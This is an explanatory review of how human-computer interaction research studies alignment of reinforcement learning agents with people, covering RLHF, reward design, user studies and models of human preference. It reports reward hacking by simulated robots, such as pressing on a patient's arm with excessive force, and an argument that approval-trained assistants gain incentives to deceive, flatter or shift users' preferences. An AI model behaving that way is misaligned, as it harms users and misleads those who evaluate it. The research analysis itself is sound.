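# Human-AI alignment in reinforcement learning systems: how human-computer interaction research studies people and learned agents

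## Learned agents, rewards and users

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score for them, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Engineers have used the method to produce programs that play Go, control simulated robots and answer questions in a chat window. Alignment here means how well such a program's behaviour matches what its users want. Machine learning researchers mostly work on the program. Human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computer systems and how to design systems for them, also examines which signals people can give a program, what they believe about it, and how their own behaviour changes once they work with it.

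### An assistant without the blueprint

Suppose a person and a program are building a house together in Minecraft, a video game in which players make things out of blocks. The person has a blueprint on the screen, and the program has to help without seeing it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) turned this situation into a test environment, which illustrates all of the basic vocabulary.

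The *agent* is the program that chooses actions. It is a *learned* agent if its behaviour came from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The *state* is the situation at one moment. Here it includes a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types (including air), as well as where the players stand and what they carry. An *action* is what the agent can do in one step. It can wait, move in one of six directions, place a block or break one. Placing a block means choosing both a position and a type, so there are over 20,000 possible actions, though only a small share are valid at any moment.

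A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation, usually by giving each possible action a probability. The assistant's policy uses the whole history of the game so far, because the assistant's only clues to the blueprint are the blocks that the person has placed and broken.

The *reward function* attaches a number to each step. In this game a correct placement or removal earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, whichever player makes it. The training software has the blueprint and can do this sum; the assistant has to act without it. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of play, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

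G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the players place a correct block, then a wrong one, then a correct one, and γ is 0.9, the return is 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.91. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which here means the highest average return over many games and houses.

That search can produce behavior that surprises the people who set it up. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that plays many games and makes the actions that led to high returns more probable. The resulting assistant built almost nothing. Their explanation is that early guesses about an unknown house are mostly wrong and lose points, while doing nothing loses none. Their own algorithm, which learns to predict the blueprint and plans from that prediction, produced an assistant that built about 27% of the house alongside a simulated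 partner.

### Why designers struggle to write the reward

The Minecraft reward was easy to write because the blueprint existed as a file, but most of what people want from a program isn't recorded in any file. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe a household robot that has to learn where its new owners keep things and which habits annoy them. They argue that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem.

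Even a designer who knows what matters has to put numbers on it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. These sensible-looking values rank a policy that crashes on one trip in ten above staying parked, which few designers would intend. The policy's expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and staying parked has the higher return only if the car crashes on more than one trip in six.

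In practice, designers guess at a reward, train the program, look at the result and adjust. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected accounts from the researchers behind eight publications on self-driving, and all eight had tuned their rewards by trial and error. A reward that is faithful to the aim can also be hard to learn from. Giving one point for a finished house and nothing before it captures the aim exactly, but a program that starts with random moves would almost never earn the point. Extra points for intermediate steps speed up learning, but they also allow *reward hacking*, which is behaviour that collects the points without achieving the aim.

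Some teams now use language models to write reward code and revise it after each round of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared such systems on simulated robots and scored the results with each task's built-in reward. A robot whose task was to scratch a patient's itching arm scored well but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. In the walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot, 9 of 67 learned policies exceeded 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted programs reached comparable scores by hopping backwards and by rocking in place. The only raters were two of the researchers, so their ratings are weak evidence of what people in general would think, but the findings about the force on the arm and the backward hopping don't depend on those ratings.

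### Signals that people can give instead

A person who can't write a reward function may still recognise good behaviour. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares such a person to a sports coach, who can't perform at the athlete's level but still gives helpful comments. Four kinds of signal from people recur in the research.

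In a *demonstration*, a person does the task and the program learns from the recording. The program can copy the recorded actions directly (behavioural cloning) or infer a reward function under which those actions are best (inverse reinforcement learning). A known weakness of copying is that a small mistake takes the program into situations the recordings do not cover, which leads to further mistakes. Demonstrations also require someone who can do the task.

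*Evaluative feedback* requires less from the person, who watches the agent and signals, with a button or a rating, whether something it has just done was good or bad. In one system that Zhang and colleagues describe, a button press counted as a reward of +0.5 or −0.5, and silence counted as zero. But silence is hard to interpret. Metz and colleagues point out that when feedback is optional, silence can mean agreement, and that volunteered comments should be weighted differently from answers to questions.

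A *correction* improves a particular piece of the agent's behaviour that the person has just seen. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes corrections on this basis from demonstrations, which stand on their own. Pushing a robot's arm into the right position is a correction, and so is breaking a misplaced block. In one of the Minecraft games, the assistant built the walls too high, the person broke one of the surplus blocks, and the assistant then removed the others. Corrections carry a lot of information, but *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that they take relatively high effort and depend on the skill of the person who makes them.

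In a *preference comparison*, the person looks at two or more pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes this from evaluative feedback, or critique, in which the person judges a single piece of behaviour. Comparisons can require little feedback. Zhang and colleagues report that in a 2017 system by Christiano and colleagues, people compared clips of one to two seconds, and the amount of feedback could be as little as 1% of the number of actions the agent took. However, watching two clips takes longer than watching one, and a choice alone does not show how much better the preferred clip was. If option A is slightly better on most occasions and option B is far better on a few, most comparisons will favour A even if B has the higher average reward. Some researchers have therefore given people a slider to mark how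 strong their preference is.

### The three steps of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such judgements into a reward. Usually, people first compare pieces of the agent's behaviour. Engineers then fit a *reward model*, typically a neural network that takes in a piece of behaviour and outputs a score. They adjust it until the pieces people preferred tend to score higher, using a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one piece to the other. Next, they train the policy by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score in place of a hand-written reward. People can then compare the improved agent's new behaviour to start the cycle again.

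For a chat assistant, the state is the conversation so far and the behaviour is a reply, so people compare two replies to the same message. Developers usually first train the model to imitate replies that people wrote, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Laidlaw and colleagues count SFT as the first stage of RLHF, so descriptions of RLHF as "three steps" do not all include the same three. During reinforcement learning, developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned model, which keeps the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model.

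The agent learns to maximise predicted human approval, but people can approve of things that do not benefit them. Laidlaw and colleagues object that this gives the assistant an incentive to deceive, because people can be fooled into approving unhelpful replies, and that scoring replies one at a time discourages it from asking what the user meant. They instead trained their Minecraft assistant in an *assistance game*, a formal model in which the person and the assistant share a goal that only the person knows at the start.

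### Users and models of users

Metz and colleagues also describe information flowing from the agent to the person, as explanations of what the agent is doing. These have to be accurate and still simple enough to follow. HCI research accordingly distinguishes two directions of adjustment. In agent-to-person alignment, training or redesign changes the agent so that it does what the person wants. In person-to-agent alignment, people change their understanding, expectations or behaviour to fit the agent as it is. The Minecraft assistant adjusts to its partner when it removes surplus blocks after one correction. If a player notices that the assistant digs out a foundation once the outline is there, and then starts every house with the outline, the player is adjusting to the assistant. The player's beliefs about how the assistant works and what it will do next are called a *mental model*.

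A *user model* is a machine's representation of what a user wants, knows and is likely to do. It can be as simple as the label "beginner" or as complex as a neural network that predicts the user's next keystroke. Developers can build it by asking people questions or by recording what they do. If the model can produce actions, it can also serve as a *simulated user*, which takes a person's place while an agent trains.

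Laidlaw and colleagues built eight such models of the human builder. An assistant trained with an inaccurate model adapts to behavior that real people don't show. After ten minutes, real participants had finished 80% of the house. A model based on nearly optimal play had finished 99%, and it predicted participants' individual moves badly. A model that imitated recordings of five people predicted moves much better but had finished only 41%. A model that combined imitation with a search for good moves had finished 75%.

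### How user studies work

To find out how an agent does with real people, researchers run experiments in which they vary one thing and measure the effect. Each version of what they vary is called a *condition*. For example, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) had people write a reward function for a navigation task on five small maps. In one condition they worked on one map at a time, and in the other they worked on all five together.

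In a *between-subjects* experiment, each participant experiences one condition, and the researchers compare groups. Participants can't carry over practice or expectations from another condition, but people differ a great deal, so the groups must be large for those differences to even out. In a *within-subjects* experiment, every participant experiences all the conditions, so the researchers can compare each person's results across conditions and need fewer participants. However, the order of the conditions matters, because participants get better with practice or get tired, and a mediocre assistant looks good after a useless one.

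The Minecraft study had a within-subjects design with 16 participants. Each built the same house five times: once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with an SFT assistant, with the assistant from the assistance game, and with an expert human player. The orders followed a Latin square, in which each condition comes equally often in first, second, third and fourth place, so that the benefit of practice is spread evenly. The study was also single-blind, meaning that participants did not know which assistant they were playing with. If the researchers had instead assigned each person to only one condition, in a between-subjects design, each condition would have had four people, and one experienced player could have skewed the result.

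In the *control* condition, participants built without an assistant, as a baseline for judging whether an assistant saved any work. The other comparisons were with the SFT assistant, which represented a standard method, and a human expert, who represented good help, although a single expert is a narrow basis for judging what good help looks like.

*Objective measures* record what happened, such as time, errors and score. Here the researchers counted the blocks each participant placed and broke, then divided by the number the same person needed alone. *Subjective measures* record what people report, mostly on rating scales. On a common type, the Likert scale, participants mark how much they agree with a statement such as "the assistant understood my intentions". On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated the SFT assistant 1.7 on average, the assistance-game assistant 3.1 and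 the human expert 4.0. The 90% confidence interval for the 3.1 was ±0.4. If the study were repeated many times, about 90% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true average. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone (p < 0.05), which means that a reduction at least this large would occur in fewer than 5% of such studies if the assistant made no difference.

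Muslimani and colleagues tested a score that shows how well a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. Eleven practitioners chose between reward functions with and without the score. With it, they more often picked a reward function that led to good behaviour (the success rate rose by 41%) and reported less mental workload. Nine of the eleven (82%) preferred having the score. Percentages from small studies like this one need to be read alongside the number of people they represent.

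Human ratings and benchmark scores can also disagree. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters judged from video whether a robot had completed its task. Their judgements followed the benchmark score closely for a robot arm pressing buttons and opening drawers, with a correlation of 0.78 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the correlation was 0.26 for the humanoid robot. The humanoid's success depended on quantities such as forward speed, which viewers find hard to judge when the gait is poor.

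## What alignment means in conceptual work and literature reviews

Researchers often mean different things by "alignment", and some never define it. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) collected 172 papers and found definitions that varied widely and were often shallow. Some papers treat alignment as coordinating the objective functions of person and machine. McKinlay and colleagues think this view comes from an influential paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an early form of the assistance game. Other papers name a broad goal but give no direction for reaching it.

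What counts as success depends on the definition of alignment. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant is aligned in the first sense, because its reward came from the player's own blueprint. But a player who can't tell what it will do next, or can't stop it from digging out a foundation, might still call it badly aligned.

### One request from start to finish

Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI*, tie alignment to a single exchange between a user and a system, in which the user gives input, the system processes it, and the user judges the output. They attach one task to each of these three steps: specification alignment, process alignment and evaluation support. In ordinary software the user picks an operation, such as sorting a column, whereas with an AI system the user describes an outcome and the system picks the operations.

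The running example is a user who types "Write a TODO app", a program that keeps a list of tasks. The request doesn't specify the platform, features or appearance. *Specification alignment* means that the user can communicate the desired outcome, check how the system interpreted it, and correct the interpretation. The system might reply that it will write a basic app in JavaScript and HTML, with buttons for adding and deleting tasks. The user might then add a constraint, such as making the code readable for a beginner.

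This step concerns only how the system interprets the user's request. If an image generator produces a photorealistic picture that lacks a detail the user asked for, the specification went wrong, and a clarifying question would help. If the picture contains everything requested but looks bad, the specification was fine but the generator isn't good enough, so a clarifying question would waste the user's time.

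*Process alignment* concerns how the system does the work. Before it writes the app, the system could list the code libraries and coding style it plans to use and let the user change them. Terry and colleagues distinguish two kinds of process alignment. *Means alignment* is about whether the method is acceptable to the user, who might forbid the system to copy code from its training data without attribution. *Control alignment* is about whether the user can steer particular steps, for example by editing an outline of the program before the system writes it.

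*Evaluation support* helps the user judge the result. The system can run the finished app in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, where the user adds a task and sees whether it appears. The user can verify the app this way, but needs more to understand it, such as comments in the code or a diagram of its parts. Verification can be very hard. Twelve referees spent four years on a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, a problem in geometry, and still couldn't certify all of the computer's calculations.

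Terry and colleagues recommend confirming the plan with the user before an action that is expensive, unsafe or impossible to undo, but they don't want users to settle everything in advance. Copilot, a commercial tool that suggests code as a programmer types, guesses what the programmer wants, and a wrong guess takes only a glance to reject. Under their recommendation, the Minecraft assistant can place blocks without asking, since the player can break a wrong one, but a robot that saws real timber should ask first.

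### When the system works differently from the user

Control over the process is the hardest of the three to provide, because an AI system may reach a result in a way that no person would. Terry and colleagues call this difference the *Process Gulf*. The name extends two terms from the design researcher Donald Norman. Users cross the Gulf of Execution when they work out how to operate an interface, and the Gulf of Evaluation when they work out what state it is in. Terry and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model, an image generator that gradually turns random noise into a picture. Someone who wants to change the picture halfway through has to deal with operations that have no counterpart in drawing.

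Agents trained by reinforcement learning can create the same gulf. The Minecraft assistant plans around its prediction of the whole house, and it has no setting that lets a player tell it to finish one wall before starting the next.

A *surrogate process* is a simpler procedure, reconstructed after the fact, that leads to the same result and that the user can edit. Terry and colleagues take their example from a spreadsheet tool by Liu and colleagues. The user types a request, and a language model writes code for it. A fixed program then translates the code, which the user never sees, into steps in plain language. The user corrects any wrong steps and resubmits them, and the system writes new code from the edited version.

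The plain-language steps describe what the code does, not the computation inside the neural network that wrote it. Terry and colleagues accept that a surrogate may not represent even the output with full fidelity. These limits hardly matter to a user debugging one spreadsheet, but they matter a good deal to someone who wants to know whether the system will handle the next request the same way.

In Liu and colleagues' user study, participants found the steps useful for understanding the code and debugging. Terry and colleagues cite this in support of process alignment. Otherwise, they apply the framework to existing systems and point out missing features. For example, an image generator could link each object named in the request to its place in the picture, so that users can check that nothing was left out. They did not test whether designers who use the framework build better systems.

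### Six things an agent could follow

Terry and colleagues take the user's goal as given. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, ask what kind of goal it should be. They list six candidates and the problems with each, drawing largely on the philosopher Iason Gabriel. The table applies each candidate to the example of someone who asks an assistant to book the cheapest flight to another city.

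| Goal | What the assistant books | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The cheapest flight, even with a night on an airport floor | Nobody can put everything they care about into an instruction |
| Intentions | A cheap flight that arrives before the meeting the person has in mind | An intention can rest on a mistake or aim at harm |
| Revealed preferences | The kind of flight the person has usually chosen | People choose things that harm them, and their preferences adapt to circumstances |
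| Informed preferences | The flight the person would choose if they knew how often each airline cancels | Somebody has to decide how to correct the choices people actually make |
| Interests | The flight that is best for the person, whether or not they agree | Having an interest in something does not make it right, and people's interests conflict |
| Values | The flight that is right by the moral standards of the individual or society | Somebody has to select the standards and decide who gets a say |

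Shen and colleagues define alignment in terms of values, in the plural, because groups differ in what they consider right. They acknowledge that they have not solved how to handle these differences.

Most reinforcement learning from people aims at revealed preferences (the third row), because reward models learn to predict people's choices. If people tend to pick replies that flatter them, a model that predicts those choices succeeds by the standard of revealed preferences but may fail by the standard of interests. Researchers therefore need a further measure to conclude that a trained agent is good for people, even when an experiment shows that people prefer its behaviour in most comparisons.

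### Two directions of adjustment

In every row of the table, the agent adjusts to people. Shen and colleagues also consider how people adjust to the agent. Their framework, *bidirectional human-AI alignment*, combines "aligning AI to humans" through training, steering and customising with "aligning humans to AI". They argue that the two belong together because each changes the conditions for the other. They cite a study by Li and colleagues in which AI assistance changed how people wrote and how they perceived writing. If developers fit an assistant to writers' habits before those writers start using it, the fit may not last.

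Four research questions organise the framework. On the AI side, Shen and colleagues ask which human values researchers have studied and how people specify them (RQ1), and how developers can integrate those values into AI (RQ2). Ratings, rankings and written principles are *explicit* feedback. The options a user discards are *implicit* feedback, and a program that imitates human judgements provides *simulated* feedback. On the human side, they ask how people learn to perceive, explain and criticise AI (RQ3), and how people and society change their behaviour in response to it (RQ4). RQ3 covers explanations, training courses and when to trust a system. RQ4 covers topics ranging from working with an AI tutor to job losses and regulation.

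In a later edition of the paper, titled *Position* and revised in September 2025, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) use the review to argue that researchers should say explicitly what they mean by alignment. The new definition refers to aligning humans "with" AI instead of "to" it, and its focus has moved from how people adapt to human agency: people should think critically when they use AI, collaborate with it effectively, and adapt society's approach so that people benefit. Some sections are still headed "Align Humans to AI" and still describe adaptation. Both editions review the same 411 papers, which run up to January 2024, so the new wording comes from a change in the argument rather than from new evidence.

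McKinlay and colleagues reach a related view from a different set of papers. They define value alignment as an ongoing process in which people and autonomous agents express abstract values and put them into practice in varied settings. The process has to manage the cognitive limits of both sides and conflicting demands from different groups. In their view, alignment has to continue after an agent's release, partly because designers can't foresee every situation the agent will encounter and because it may influence the values of the people around it.

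### What the reviewed papers cover

Shen and colleagues started with 34,213 publications, nearly all from conferences on HCI, language processing and machine learning. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed these to 2,136. The team then kept the 411 papers that could help answer at least one of six questions, such as how developers integrate human values into AI or which interface designs support collaboration, and that met none of its exclusion criteria.

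Other researchers would have trouble repeating the keyword step. Shen and colleagues say they kept any paper with at least one term from their list. But the list includes "model" and "algorithm", and most machine learning abstracts contain one or the other, so this rule should have kept far more than 6% of the pool. Perhaps they required terms from several groups at once.

Thirteen researchers from different fields read and coded the papers, and the framework came from their notes. Two authors then independently marked which of its topics each paper investigated. Their rate of agreement was 0.78, not corrected for chance. If a topic occurs in one paper in ten, two coders who mark papers at random at that rate will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because neither marked the topic. Small differences between topics may therefore be unreliable, though large ones are probably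 real.

On the AI side, most papers rely on explicit feedback, and few use implicit or simulated feedback. Researchers concentrate on the training stage and pay little attention to adjusting a system while someone is using it. They also evaluate systems with automatic measures much more often than with human participants. On the human side, many papers try to explain an AI system's decisions so that users understand and trust it. Far fewer teach AI literacy, the general skills of using and criticising AI. Many papers study collaboration, but most of them assume that the AI is an assistant with less ability than the person. Little research explores long-term effects on behaviour and social relationships.

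Shen and colleagues also listed 69 human values, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values and on the papers themselves. For more than 20 of them, including loyalty, obedience and protecting the environment, they found no papers. Some of these gaps depend on labelling. The list marks health as unstudied, although the same edition cites a paper on mental health as an example of research on security and tradition.

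Part of the imbalance in feedback comes from a division of labour between fields. Researchers in machine learning and language processing collect ratings and text to use as training data. HCI researchers record a wider range of signals, including sketches and location, but they analyse these to understand what users do, and the signals seldom reach the people who train the models.

Shen and colleagues concentrated on language models that work with text. They excluded games, physical robots, self-driving vehicles and spoken interaction, so a study like the Minecraft one would not have qualified. They also excluded agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents because, they argued, such agents overfit to their training partners and do not generalise well to people. Later researchers could test that claim. Because of these exclusions, a topic that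 Shen and colleagues call neglected may still have a substantial literature in robotics or games research.

McKinlay and colleagues' review has a narrower base. They searched one database, Scopus, for computer science papers published up to November 2023 and got 734 results. They kept 128 after screening and added 44 from the reference lists of those papers. They then dropped 87 of the 172, mainly papers on governance, the moral status of machines or one specific value, and analysed the remaining 85 in full. One person did all the coding, so there is no agreement rate between coders.

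McKinlay and colleagues sorted the literature into short abstracts of future work, longer research proposals, reviews, theory proposals, and papers that develop a technique. They had no category for experiments with users, which could appear only as part of a paper in another category. They conclude that the field consists largely of techniques and of proposals for how to think about the problem. Their selection rules made this result more likely, because a paper had to try to define value alignment and also discuss its challenges, and many user studies do neither. The result is still consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that researchers seldom evaluate aligned systems with people.

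Reviews of this sort can show where researchers have put their effort, but the number of papers on a method is no evidence that it works. Only experiments with users can settle whether a method helps them. For example, explanations are among the most popular topics on the human side, but Shen and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which explanations that developers considered effective did not help users detect an AI system's errors.

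### Should people be aligned to AI?

One objection to the idea that people should adjust to AI is that, if this adjustment also counts as "alignment", developers can claim progress while users do the work. When a system serves its users badly, the developer can redesign it or leave the users to adapt, and leaving them to adapt is usually cheaper for the developer.

Terry and colleagues cite several studies in which people struggled to word prompts so that a language model would do what they wanted. One remedy is to help people write better prompts, and Shen and colleagues list tools for this under RQ4. Another is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model to follow plainly worded requests. According to Terry and colleagues, this seems to improve specification alignment. Training users takes time for every user, and perhaps again whenever the model changes, whereas the developer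 tunes each model once.

Changing the system also burdens users. Terry and colleagues suggest that an interface could use reinforcement learning to experiment with its own design, such as by testing whether a user does better with code, a plain-language version or both. They add that earlier research on adaptive interfaces found that people have to relearn an interface when it changes and get frustrated. Some adjustment by users is unavoidable, and the argument is about how much developers may reasonably expect.

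Influence is a more serious worry than effort. Shen and colleagues, quoting earlier research, write that agents affect people's actions "and even their underlying intentions and strategies". An agent that learns from approval can raise its score by doing what people approve of or by changing what they approve of. Since preferences adapt to circumstances, people who have lived with a system for a while may sincerely prefer what it does. Their ratings would then show good alignment, even though the people had changed more than the system had.

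*Position* contains a reply in its emphasis on agency. On this reading, people align with AI by understanding it, criticising it and choosing to adapt to it. For Shen and colleagues, this includes auditing systems for ethical problems, trusting an unreliable system less, and deciding not to adopt one at all. Someone who learns that a chat assistant invents references, and starts checking them, has adapted to the assistant and is better off for it. Learned agents will keep making mistakes, and users will form beliefs about them anyway, so it's better if those beliefs are accurate. Shen and colleagues also argue that people who understand a system can specify what they want from it more clearly, which helps align AI with people.

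This is a good defense of critical understanding, but it doesn't fit everything the framework puts under the same heading. The framework also includes misinformation, job displacement and shifts in social norms there, and hardly anyone chooses those. A worker who retrains after losing a job to automation has adapted, but it would be odd to say that she is now better aligned with AI. Experiments and long-term observation can help show how people change around a system, but whether they ought to change needs a separate argument in each case. That argument has to consider whether they knew what they were agreeing to and whether the system could have been redesigned instead.

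Researchers can easily miss this distinction if they rely on ordinary performance measures. Suppose one Minecraft player starts with the outline to get more help from the assistant, and another gives up on unusual houses because the assistant keeps tearing them down. Both finish sooner and place fewer blocks than before, so an experiment that measured only time and blocks would record the same improvement for both. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask each player before the first game what kind of house they wanted to build.

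## Mathematical theory of the user

To learn from people, an agent needs an assumption about how their desires lead to their actions. A Minecraft player who stops building unusual houses may have wanted plain ones all along or may have given up, and an agent can't tell which from the blocks alone. Researchers can state such assumptions mathematically and derive their consequences. They can prove that an inference is impossible, or that an assistant should wait before it helps, but each result holds only for users who behave as the assumptions require.

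### The noisy-rational model

Most algorithms that learn from people assume a *noisy-rational* user, who picks better options more often but not always. If two pieces of behaviour have returns R₁ and R₂, the probability that the person chooses the first is

P(first) = e^(bR₁) / (e^(bR₁) + e^(bR₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(R₁ − R₂)))

The number b is the *rationality parameter*. At b = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either option, and as b grows the person becomes nearly certain to choose the better one. With returns of 2 and 1, the person chooses the better option 73% of the time at b = 1 and 95% of the time at b = 3. These percentages depend only on the difference between the returns, so they are the same for returns of 102 and 101.

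The formula is older than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which engineers use it to fit the reward model. Economists and psychologists call it the Luce-Shepard choice rule, after work from the late 1950s, and physicists call the same mathematical form the Boltzmann distribution.

A learning algorithm uses the formula in reverse to infer returns from choices. Suppose an observer sees someone pick the first option 73% of the time. The natural logarithm of the odds, 0.73/0.27, is about 1, and under the formula it equals b × (R₁ − R₂). An observer who assumes b = 1 infers a gap of about 1 between the returns, which is correct if the person's b is 1, while one who assumes b = 3 infers a gap of only about one third.

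This mistake is harmless if it shrinks every gap by the same factor, because the ranking of behaviours and the best policy stay the same. It does harm when the assistant compares the gap with a penalty it knows from another source. If switching to the better option carries a penalty of 0.5, shrinking the gap from 1 to one third makes the assistant reject a switch that is worthwhile.

Using a single b also causes errors when b varies between kinds of choice. For example, a person might choose music carelessly (b = 1) and medicine carefully (b = 3). If two songs differ in value by 1, the person chooses the better one 73% of the time. If two medicines differ by 0.5, the person chooses the better one 82% of the time. An observer who uses the same b for both will conclude that the medicines differ more than the songs, although they differ half as much.

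### What people compare

The formula needs a return for each option, but people in RLHF studies usually judge short clips from the middle of a task. Most algorithms use the sum of the rewards inside the clip, which researchers call the *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare *regret* instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Where actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

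regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

Here V is the best return still possible from a given situation. Regret is zero for perfect behaviour and positive for anything worse. Under the choice formula, the user is more likely to choose the clip with the lower regret.

A vehicle loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips sum to −2, so the summed-reward account predicts that people choose each clip half the time. V(start) is −5, and after two steps away the vehicle is seven steps from the goal, so the regret of that clip is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives the same value for a similar pair. The regret of the other clip is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. At b = 1, the regret account predicts that people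 choose the clip that moves towards the goal 98% of the time.

The two accounts can also favour opposite clips. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall, ending just before the crash, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum, because the scrape loses points and the crash into the wall hasn't happened yet. The second has the lower regret, and most people would presumably prefer it.

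The accounts also differ in how they treat luck. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has one chance in a thousand of paying 500. Buying it loses 0.5 on average, so the decision has a regret of 0.5 even if the ticket wins, whereas the sum of rewards for a winning ticket is 499. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, therefore treat *change in expected return* as a third account. Like regret, it adds the value of the final situation, but good luck increases it. It agrees with regret when there are no chance events.

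Knox and colleagues also proved that a learner can recover more from regret than from summed reward. In the vehicle example, adding 2 to the reward of every step makes each step earn 1 instead of costing 1. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the summed-reward account predicts the same choices as before, and no number of such comparisons would reveal the error. However, an agent trained on the new reward earns more the longer it wanders, so it avoids the goal. Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their own experiments and suggest that it partly explains why researchers often make every task run for a fixed time.

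Their second example shows that a learner that assumes people compare outcomes by summed reward needs those people to make mistakes. A gamble pays either 11 or −10 with equal chances, and a safe option pays 0. The gamble averages 0.5, so it is worth taking. If the prize were 9, the gamble would average −0.5 and the safe option would be better. A person who never errs prefers winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases, so the learner can't distinguish the two gambles from that person's choices. Mistakes solve this in principle, because people err more often when the gap between two rewards is small. In practice, no study collects enough answers to measure the difference. At b = 1, the person would choose safety over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons with the prize of 11 and once in 8,000 with the prize of 9.

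Regret avoids both problems because every optimal clip has zero regret and ranks first. With unlimited comparisons of all possible clips, a learner can identify which actions are optimal. The proof assumes that people's choices follow regret. This requires them to recognise optimal behaviour when they see it, which a novice watching two chess moves can't do.

To test the description against people, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game on a grid, with rewards explained as sums of money, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. They scored each account by its average prediction error on choices not used for fitting, so lower scores are better. Random guessing scored 0.69, summed reward 0.62 and regret 0.57, which roughly correspond to assigning probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% to the participants' actual choices. Regret fits better than summed reward, but both leave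 most of the variation in individual answers unexplained.

The choice between the two accounts doesn't always matter. If two clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, their regrets differ by the same amount as their sums of reward. Interfaces can also bring annotators closer to a chosen account. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training and question wording can both do this.

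### Goals and irrationality

Every method so far fixes the link between goals and behaviour in advance, for example with the noisy-rational formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't learn both this link and the person's goals from behaviour alone.

One model describes a person by two unknowns. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The *planner* p turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy π, where p(R) = π. For every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

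One person's behaviour therefore fits several absurd explanations as well as a sensible one. She may want nothing and act from fixed habit. She may be perfectly rational and always want exactly the action she takes. Or she may want the opposite and always choose the worst action for getting it. All of these explanations predict the same actions in every situation, so watching her for longer doesn't help to tell them apart.

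Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and decides to call. She may want money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by losing to him, and expect to lose because he is playing confidently. The two goals are opposites, but both lead her to call.

This differs from a milder ambiguity that researchers have known about since inverse reinforcement learning began. Even if a person is perfectly rational, several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work showing that observations from several environments can reduce this ambiguity. A shopper who always walks to the nearest bakery may like that bakery or dislike walking, and seeing where the shopper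 goes when it is closed helps to tell which. But this observation helps only if the observer already assumes that the shopper acts rationally.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. The absurd explanations are among the shortest, because they can be built from the policy with a few lines of code. Reversing the signs of a sensible planner and its reward also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish a goal from its opposite.

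They also argue informally that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record many particular facts about human error, such as that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They label this part a conjecture. The whole result also depends on using a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but that would only move the assumption about people into the design of the language.

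Inference becomes possible again once the observer adds what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People routinely judge one another's goals and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Asking Alice what she wants also requires such assumptions, because her answer is itself behaviour, and the listener has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

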